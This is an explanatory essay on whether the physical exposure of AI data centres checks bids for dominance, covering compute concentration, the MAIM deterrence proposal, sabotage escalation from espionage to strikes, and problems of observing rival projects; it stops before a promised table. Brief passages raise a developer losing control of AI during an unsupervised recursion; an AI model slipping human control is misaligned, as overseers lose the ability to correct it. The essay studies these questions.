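# The Physical Vulnerability of AI Computing as a Check on State and Corporate Dominance

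## What AI computing depends on and how exposure could limit power

Compute is the AI industry's word for the chips that train and run AI models, and the equipment that keeps those chips working. Much of it sits in very large buildings that need constant electricity and that an enemy could bomb, burn or cut off. Some strategists conclude that no state or company could use AI to dominate the rest, because the others could break its machines first. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with a real example of physical damage, from March 2026, when Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Whether the strategists are right depends first on what these machines are and where they are located.

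### Inside an AI data centre

Epoch AI, a research group, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, that run specialised AI hardware under a shared owner or operator. It estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and building permits. The hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform trillions of simple calculations a second, or equivalents that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

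Training is the computation that produces a model. The chips process an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) explains that a recent training run for a leading model takes about 10^26 calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time someone makes a request. A single answer takes around 100 trillion (10^14) calculations, so one training run takes as much computing as roughly a trillion answers.

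Answering a billion users also takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. In 2024, most of the company's research and training compute went to experiments, and only a minor part to final training runs. One campus can run inference, experiments and training at the same time, and outsiders often cannot tell which customer is using which chips, or for what.

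The two jobs make different demands on a site. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results continually, so builders link them into what is effectively one machine. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* explains that the company stacked server racks on two floors at its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin so that each rack connects to those above or below as well as alongside. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* says the cabling there would circle the planet four times. TechInformed reported that Microsoft has also connected the Wisconsin campus to another in Atlanta so that the two can work together, using a network to which the company added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year.

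Inference is easier to divide, since one user's question does not depend on another's. The sources differ on how near to the user it must happen. Brookings calls inference sensitive to delay and sees a benefit in placing it close to customers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a signal in fibre covers the 10,000 km from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model needs some ten seconds to write a thousand words. Distance therefore hardly matters for written answers, but it matters more for a self-driving car or a video game.

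All these chips use a lot of power in an unusually small space. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that it uses more than 100 kilowatts, ten times as much as an ordinary server rack and enough for 100 American homes. Air cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, and large chillers release it into the atmosphere. The chillers have to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them, so a big AI site is very hard to hide.

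The electricity comes from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both. Diesel generators take over when the main supply fails. Plans for one campus that serves the AI developer Anthropic include 238 of these generators, though US air-pollution rules effectively limit them to short periods of use.

The remaining input is people. About 3,000 workers were on site at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025, and a finished data centre needs permanent staff. AI computing also depends on the engineers who design chips and models. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, treat this skilled workforce as slow and expensive for a country to create.

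### How concentrated compute is

Analysts measure compute in "H100-equivalents" or by IT power. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, a million of Google's newer TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. IT power is the electrical capacity of a site's computing hardware in megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 percent on top of that.

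Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Electricity is part of the reason for this concentration. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need up to 30 gigawatts (GW) by late 2027. That equals about 5 percent of power generation in the United States and 2.5 percent in China, but half in France and 90 percent in Britain.

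Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, but that figure excludes smuggled chips, which probably explains part of the gap between it and the 10 percent of compute located in China.

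The companies that build the best-known models often rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, mostly from the giants just named. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are median estimates with wide margins of error. Together the five used about 6 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so a large share of AI chips was being used for something other than frontier models.

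The single site is the level that matters most for physical attack. In September 2026, 86 sites held an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By late November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The five largest, all American, account for 28 percent of that power. The table gives their size in late November and their users as Epoch AI listed them in June.

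| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that the largest campus now planned, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

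These numbers are estimates, and about one in five of the power figures is likely to be off by a factor of more than 1.4. Coverage is also thinner outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents for the Chinese site that Epoch has studied most closely, in Inner Mongolia. But in August, Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW site and switched on part of it. More than half of the world's AI compute was outside the 86 mapped sites, some of it in data centres too small to find easily.

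### Dominance and deterrence

Dominance here means a lead in AI large enough that one state or company could impose its will on the others and they could not resist. This is a much stronger condition than leading a market or briefly having the best model.

How compute turns into that kind of power is open to dispute. Clancy and Naugle simply assume that a country's AI power follows from its total computing capacity, and they diagram a competition in which each side tries to build up its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff and can try to degrade the other's. The diagram is useful because it treats construction and sabotage in the same way. But it contains no numbers and leaves out improvements in method that would let a country do more with fewer chips.

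Deterrence is the practice of discouraging an act before anyone commits it. Deterrence by punishment threatens to take away something the opponent values more than the act. Deterrence by denial makes the act look futile. The Atlantic Council quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who describes it as "convincing an opponent that he will not attain his goals on the battlefield". Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a parked car. An owner who fits an alarm and leaves nothing on the seat can make a thief try another car without threatening anyone.

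Denial is useful even if the warning fails. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out that the power to deny helps a state fend off an attack as well as influence the attacker's calculations beforehand.

Exposed compute could serve either form of deterrence. A rival that can wreck a training campus before the model is ready practises denial, because the bid for dominance would then fail. A rival that threatens to destroy the campus if its owner starts bullying other countries practises punishment. Epoch AI put the cost of one such campus, Abilene, at $32 billion. The same missile could carry out either threat, but denial requires the owner to believe that the project cannot succeed, while punishment requires it to believe that the losses would outweigh the gains from success.

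### The argument as five conditions

Exposure, the degree to which others can disable an owner's compute by physical means, limits power only if five things are true together.

1. Dependence on concentrated compute: the owner cannot gain or keep dominance without large amounts of compute in a limited number of places.
2. Reach: someone else has the means to disable that compute.
3. Will: that party is prepared to do it, and the owner believes so.
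4. Lasting loss: the owner needs long enough to recover that the balance between the two sides changes.
5. No timely escape: the owner cannot protect the compute, or move it out of danger, before the blow falls.

Suppose a state called Astria is using two giant campuses to train a model that would let it disable its neighbours' defences. One neighbour, Belmar, warns that it will destroy both campuses if the training continues. With all five conditions met, Astria has good reason to stop.

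The check fails if any one of the five conditions is missing, even when the other four hold. Astria's engineers might find a method so efficient that a few hundred ordinary computer rooms are enough, and the campuses no longer matter. Belmar's missiles might be unable to get through Astria's air defences. Astria's leaders might carry on because they know Belmar is terrified of the war that would follow a strike. If Belmar does strike, Astria might rent replacement chips from an ally and resume within a month from a saved copy of the half-trained model. Or Astria might take the warning seriously and spend the next year moving its chips under a mountain while Belmar is still negotiating.

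An argument that requires five conditions to hold is weaker than it looks. If each condition independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real conditions are not independent, so this figure is only a warning against assuming that five plausible claims make a plausible conclusion.

Whether a strike causes a lasting loss also depends on how far ahead Astria is. If it is twelve months ahead and the strike delays it by six, it is still six months ahead. The delay has to be at least as long as the lead to erase it. A shorter delay helps only if the others use the time, for example to build defences or reach an agreement.

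### Stopping the attempt and restraining the use

A threat to compute might restrain an owner at two moments, and the conditions for this are easier to meet at one than at the other. The first is during the attempt to gain dominance, while the owner is still building or training. Destroying the research and training compute, much of which is in tightly linked clusters, can then prevent the decisive model from existing. But a rival must judge from outside what the project will be able to do and what its owner intends, and must be willing to strike before anyone has been harmed.

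Rivals can try to check the use of a model only once it exists. By then the provocation may be plain, but destroying the campus that trained the model would not delete copies of its weights, a computer file the owner can store in many places. Rivals would have to disable the inference compute, the hardware that runs the model. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, who teach at the US Naval War College, write for the Modern War Institute that running a model for users takes about half the power of a training facility and can happen in scattered places. This may make inference compute harder to disable, but an owner who uses a running AI system to coerce others needs it every day, so even a short interruption could matter.

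If rivals can still disable the compute on which an owner's power rests, they can resist, so by definition the owner does not yet fully dominate them. An owner who does has presumably already dealt with their missiles and saboteurs. A check on use can therefore keep a strong lead from becoming dominance, but it cannot be relied on to undo complete dominance.

Three positions follow from the argument. The first is that exposure does limit power, because rivals will sabotage any project that seeks dominance. Its proponents call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The second is that threats against data centres are too weak to restrain anyone or dangerous enough to start a war. The third is that owners can escape exposure altogether by hardening their sites, scattering them, or moving chips into orbital data centres, which are satellites that would run AI on solar power.

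## The case that mutual sabotage restrains a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang was still running Scale AI, which prepares training data, and left a few months later to lead Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The three define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their strategy also includes keeping AI chips away from terrorists and strengthening American industry, but most of the debate has been about MAIM.

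### Why a rival would act

The argument starts with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the fullest later statement of the case, imagine superhuman AI scientists producing new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. These might include a missile defence good enough to make other countries' nuclear forces useless. A nuclear power can tolerate a rival's larger navy because its own missiles guarantee its survival, but it could not safely tolerate losing that guarantee. Promises would not help much, since Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful purposes.

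The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, but *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an "intelligence recursion" could turn a gap that small into a permanent one. In a recursion, AI systems would carry out all AI research and development without human help, with each generation designing the next at machine speed. Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt told a Washington audience that a country six months behind would have to consider bombing its opponent's data centres, because it could never catch up later. Rivals would have much less reason to take such a risk if a recursion turned out to be slow or ran into limits that held everyone back.

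Rivals also have to worry that the project's owner might lose control of the resulting AI, since people would supervise very little of the work during a recursion. Losing control would endanger the owner's allies as well as its enemies, and might leave everyone at the mercy of the AI. If the owner kept control, its rivals might still be at its mercy. A rival therefore does not need to work out which outcome is more likely before it decides to interfere.

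The next premise is that sabotage is easier than protection. Hendrycks and Khoja point to billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings, lax security at most AI laboratories, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Because an attacker needs only one exploitable weakness, the owner has to close all of them, and the time and money this takes slow down the owner's project.

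Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from these premises that states will disable any rival AI project they find threatening enough, and that each state must expect others to do the same to its own. They think this could restrain all the powers without a treaty, as long as each understands its position.

Governments have sabotaged technology that frightened them before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes a similar arrangement and says it "may be a default", cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But the threat alone did not persuade any of these countries to stop, and North Korea built its bomb anyway. None of the targets was a great power with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China both are.

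The word "assured" in MAIM also sets a high standard. If a government valued dominance at fifty times the project's cost, a 2 percent chance of success would justify the expense. A threat to the project alone would therefore deter it only if sabotage were almost certain to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that carries on, because that government would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would warn other governments about its intentions. They could still stop it by force, though by then deterrence would have failed.

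### The escalation ladder

The paper ranks the possible forms of interference from mildest to most violent. The mildest is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and how far along it is. Covert sabotage is the next step, in which insiders or hackers spoil the work so that the finished model performs poorly. Overt cyberattacks go further and disrupt a data centre or its supplies. Kinetic strikes on data centres are more severe still. The final step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI or begins escalating towards conventional and nuclear war.

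Climbing the escalation ladder is meant to send a warning as well as do damage. Hendrycks and Khoja describe states using successive steps to show growing discomfort and a readiness to go further. Covert sabotage is not well suited to this, because an owner who blames a failed training run on a software fault will miss the warning. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who did it. That is reasonable, but the owner must at least suspect sabotage.

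Hendrycks and colleagues call kinetic strikes "likely unnecessary" because they expect quieter methods to be enough. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so interference is easy to disguise, and corrupting a model causes far less diplomatic trouble than destroying a building. They therefore want states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that no leader has to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME the same week as the paper, they asked the United States to expand that capability and to watch its adversaries' AI programmes more closely.

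In the original argument, physically attacking data centres is mainly a last resort, which would matter much more if the quieter methods stopped working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if leading AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". The original argument's confidence that nobody will need to bomb data centres therefore rests partly on AI companies continuing to have poor security.

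### Why the authors think protection fails

An owner might try to make its data centre too strong to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no current defence can protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. The owner would therefore have to build underground, which they estimate would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary site, though they give no source for the figure.

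If the estimate is right, a campus that takes two years to build above ground would take six to ten years to build underground, and that delay alone could defeat the purpose of building there. If the record for power capacity at a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would grow about 28-fold during the four extra years that even the quickest underground build would take. A state that built underground would probably be far behind its rivals by the time it finished. This calculation assumes that large sites remain necessary and that rivals can keep building them at the same rate.

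The paper adds that burial would cost far more and that cooling such a large machine would be hard. The site would still need staff, any of whom might work for a rival, and software that might be hacked. It would also be exposed during construction, when other states would have years to notice the digging and could threaten something else the owner values. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote more cautiously that data centres "cannot easily be placed underground".

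### Vulnerability by agreement

The paper also recommends that states not try to fortify their data centres, an idea it takes from the nuclear age. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither had anything to gain by starting a war.

A good missile defence would have upset this balance. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles fired in revenge might be tempted to strike first, and its opponent, fearing that, might strike even sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to limit their defences to two sites each, which left almost all of both countries open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding about AI, and think even a rumour that a state was fortifying its data centres could cause alarm. A state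 that refrains from hardening them shows the others that they could still stop it, which gives them less reason to attack early.

The comparison has limits. MAD left cities exposed but required each side to keep enough weapons safe, for example in submarines, to hit back, whereas MAIM requires the dangerous project itself to stay exposed. The treaty also concerned two countries with thousands of warheads each, while many of the biggest AI sites belong to companies, whose customers and shareholders would not normally want the sites left open to attack. And an agreement to remain vulnerable lasts only as long as both sides want it to, as the United States showed by withdrawing from the treaty in 2002.

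Hendrycks and Khoja have since called the parallel with MAD "pedagogical", meaning that it explains the idea but doesn't prove it. They stress that MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM is preemption. A state disables a rival's project before anyone can use its product, so the state doesn't need an arsenal that could survive a first strike. This distinction answers some complaints that MAIM does not resemble MAD closely enough, but it also makes MAD's record of preventing nuclear war only weak evidence that MAIM would work.

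### What the standoff would need

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to tell one another which activities would provoke sabotage and what would follow at each step, so that a government whose data centre suddenly fails does not mistake a limited warning for the start of a war. The clearest threshold they offer is the intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AIs engineer their own successors without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would clearly justify disruption.

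Large data centres should be built far from cities, much as the superpowers placed many of their missile silos in sparsely populated areas. Fewer people would then die in an attack, and the threat to strike would be more believable because the attacker would have less to fear from world opinion. AI companies have mostly chosen sites for other reasons, such as power supply, and the largest data centre, Colossus 2, is in Memphis.

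Inspection is meant to show rivals what a data centre is doing, so that they are less likely to disable one that only answers customers' questions or to panic over a harmless project. Because inspectors might carry away trade secrets, one proposal is to have an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the owner has kept to the agreed limits. Its proponents call for inspection partly because they think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand it. Shared off-switches would go further by letting the parties halt a project without attacking it.

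Tracking chips matters too, because a threat cannot restrain a terrorist group that does not care about the consequences. For the same reason, the paper recommends that AI developers protect themselves against terrorists. It does not advise security strong enough to keep out the most capable states. This fits the rest of the plan, since a laboratory that no foreign government could penetrate would weaken the deterrent.

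*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives two conditions for stability: each side must be able to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. The paper's measures would mostly improve visibility. But better visibility could also undermine stability if an inspection revealed that a rival was much closer to superintelligence than anyone had thought.

### Description and advice

The argument partly describes the world and partly recommends a policy, and the authors have been inconsistent about where the description ends. In the paper's abstract, MAIM "already" describes the position of the AI superpowers, but in one of the paper's answers to common questions, the regime "may soon exist". In TIME, the authors wrote that they "expect it will become the default regime". *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the post with which Hendrycks launched the paper,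 stated that rivals "may preventively sabotage" a dangerous project. The later text of the paper says only that they may threaten to do so.

The claim that states have the means to spy on and sabotage rival AI projects is the best supported. Large data centres are exposed, and intelligence agencies hardly need a new doctrine to spy on them. It is much less clear that states already expect sabotage and hold back because of it. Hendrycks and Khoja name no government or company that has slowed an AI project for this reason. They also say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, which MAIM is supposed to discourage. Those companies either do not believe the threat or think it is too far off to affect their plans.

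The paper's advice can still be good if its description of a standoff is premature. States might be wise to agree on thresholds and inspections precisely because no stable standoff exists yet. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's centre, likewise presents the paper as a strategy that "policymakers must put" into action. But good recommendations would not prove that vulnerability to sabotage already restrains anyone.

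Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual sabotage can hold off destabilising work on superintelligence "for some years", until states move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. On this view, the vulnerability of compute gives governments time, and the benefit depends on how they use that time.

### How the case has changed since 2025

The original paper used "MAIM" for the situation that states would fall into by default. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling that default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened governments attack whenever they think they must, and using "MAIM" for the safer framework that states could build out of it. With this change, they claim less about the present, and the recommendations become essential to the argument.

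The two authors also relaxed their demands, and now say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether if it pushes developers towards slower and less risky methods. They answered critics who thought the thresholds too vague by arguing that some ambiguity is helpful, since American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response. They expect a recursion to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. If it took days, as one critic fears, the threshold would have to be set at an earlier stage of development.

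Events in 2026 have partly favoured the paper's case. An open letter of 28 July warned of the risks of a recursion, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* in the AI Safety Newsletter, which comes from Hendrycks's centre. In AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, Felix Choussat argued that the United States and China could already police a slowdown without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. By the autumn the two governments had begun a dialogue on AI, according to the AI Safety Newsletter (2026). Inspection by auditors could eventually replace much of the espionage and sabotage that the paper first relied on.

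Others have taken up the more violent steps on the ladder. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a national security adviser during the Obama years, urged the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Schmidt now has a direct interest in the safety of data centres. Blum (2026) reported in January that Schmidt had launched a company to develop power and data centre campuses in West Texas.

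Washington had still not adopted the kind of declared policy that MAIM calls for by July 2026, when the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* listed a national AI deterrence strategy as "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". The strategy it proposes would deter other countries from sabotaging American AI, with sanctions among the possible responses. MAIM would instead require the United States to accept that its own data centres must remain open to such sabotage.

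## The case that threats against data centres are weak or dangerous

Most critics of MAIM accept that a powerful state could wreck a rival's data centre. They doubt that the state would know when to attack or that its rival would believe the threat, and some think the threat would make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of these critics in September 2025. Since then, AI companies have disclosed a good deal about their unreleased models, and most of it is relevant to whether a rival could judge their progress from outside.

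### Whether rivals can see a dangerous project

Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what its chips are computing. Jason Ross Arnold's article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) treats this as MAIM's central weakness. States would mainly watch compute, chips and data centres because they can count them, but progress may depend just as much on better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data, which are much harder to see. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost far less than leading American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

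A state that watches the wrong things might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. American analysts could see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when China was preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they could overlook a new model design until China was dominant. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, which is a lot for any intelligence service to follow. Spying on them is also provocative, because an agent who can find out how far a project has progressed may be able to steal its methods.

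Much of the evidence from 2026 supports Arnold. In November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had disclosed an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, its best at the time, and said it did not plan to release it. A foreign government could once get a fair idea of an American laboratory's progress by paying for a subscription, but today it would underestimate that progress.

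Counting chips can mislead in the other direction. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations each to train, and that people often overestimate the number, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, about 32,000 of them could finish a 10^26-calculation run in three months. They would supply around 2 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2, the largest campus on Epoch AI's list, so satellite images would look much the same with or without the run.

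*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that McCandlish's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest could still have used more compute. The experiments before a final training run may also be harder to hide than the run itself, since they take more compute.

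Even invited inspectors can have trouble interpreting what they see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. Anthropic then removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. A foreign intelligence service would normally see less than METR did and could not ask the staff to explain it.

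Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They reply that it would do so in any race for superintelligence, because frightened states would be tempted to attack early whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They add that MAIM at least includes inspections, which would improve visibility.

*Refining MAIM* (2025) had already pointed out that the plan for getting the inspections is circular. David Abecassis wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. A state is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections it cannot tell which projects are dangerous. Abecassis thinks it would have to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, which other states would resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja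 would instead start with ordinary espionage, which they think works well while laboratories are so badly protected, and develop inspections from there.

That is a reasonable start, but the objection remains. Poor visibility may be a problem for everyone, but it affects MAIM more directly than it does most policies, because the threat restrains an owner only if rivals can tell when to carry it out.

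### Where the threshold lies

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has nothing like it, because progress comes in small steps and no single step looks worth a war. Strategists call this problem "salami slicing", where an owner who advances gradually never gives its rivals a good moment to act.

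MIRI objects that MAIM's clearest threshold, the start of an intelligence recursion, is close to the last point at which a state could react. The gap between an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software, and a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal might be very small, and rivals would have to notice and respond before AI crossed it.

An earlier threshold has its own problems. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so a government could not easily forbid one and allow the other. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a model considerably after testing it by training it further or giving it better tools. MIRI would therefore set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could detect violations more easily,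 but countries would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. They cite the American threat to answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and the law, which requires "reasonable" behaviour without defining it precisely. They accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work) is too vague a threshold to influence anyone. Regular talks could make the line clearer, and if talks failed, a mild first act of sabotage would show the data centre's owner that it had gone too far.

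Events in 2026 suggest that a recursion may arrive gradually. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. People still take part in AI development, so this is not yet a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, but a nervous rival might think it close enough to count.

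Companies have trouble judging whether their models have crossed the thresholds they set themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If reviewers with inside access can't be sure whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a foreign government will find it even harder to judge.

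A numerical limit might be easier to agree on. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. He admitted that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but warned that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems. Only the laboratory can take the measurement, so a foreign government would have to trust the result or send inspectors.

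Hendrycks and Khoja are partly right about thresholds, because vague threats do deter people. But such threats work best when the forbidden act is unmistakable once it has happened, as a nationwide blackout would be, whereas the start of a recursion might be obvious only in retrospect.

### Threatening a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of sabotage can itself be deterred, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review indicated that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and a missile strike on a data centre would probably cause even more anger. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that people currently regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

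Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that an owner who gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and one who defies it and is attacked loses much the same thing, so the owner might as well carry on and find out whether its rival is bluffing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND that appeared the same month as the MAIM paper.

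A threat to sabotage only an AI project may not deter a determined government, but a rival could also threaten targets unrelated to AI. MIRI expects that it would have to, because sabotaging the project alone would probably only slow it down. The broader threat could start a war, because it would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which strategists generally consider more likely to escalate.

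Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that MAIM is coercive, arguing that the bid for total dominance is the real aggression and sabotage is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift in favour of MAIM, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also doubt that a government would press on regardless if it expected a series of responses from its rivals. Jacob Stokes's call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres suggests that opinion may be shifting.

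A change of opinion would make a strike easier to justify but not much safer, since the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American nuclear threat as proof that an ambiguous warning can prevent cyberattacks on the power grid. If it can, it might also prevent a major cyberattack on an American AI project, and MAIM depends on China being willing to launch one.

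A state might well risk covert sabotage of a data centre, since nobody is likely to start a nuclear war over a training run that produced a poor model for no clear reason. Threats of more overt attacks, especially missile strikes, are much less believable, so an owner who can stop covert sabotage may not fear them.

Owners can also deliberately make the threat less believable. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative policy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while hardening them and hiding their progress. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath their essay, called such a promise "effective hardening" and thought it plausible, though destabilising. The policy has some support. The industry, government and civil-society leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI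 assets as their top priority.

### How a leader might weigh a strike

Suppose that Astria and Belmar, the two imaginary states from earlier, both have nuclear weapons, and that Belmar's president must decide whether to bomb Astria's AI campuses. Her advisers give her three estimates:

- If Belmar does nothing, Astria has a 30 percent chance of gaining dominance.
- A strike would cut that chance by half, to 15 percent.
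- A strike would carry a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war.

She counts Astrian dominance as a loss of 100 points and nuclear war as a loss of 300. Striking has an expected loss of 45 points, with 15 from the remaining chance of dominance (0.15 × 100) and 30 from the chance of war (0.10 × 300). Waiting has an expected loss of only 30 (0.30 × 100), so she should wait. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

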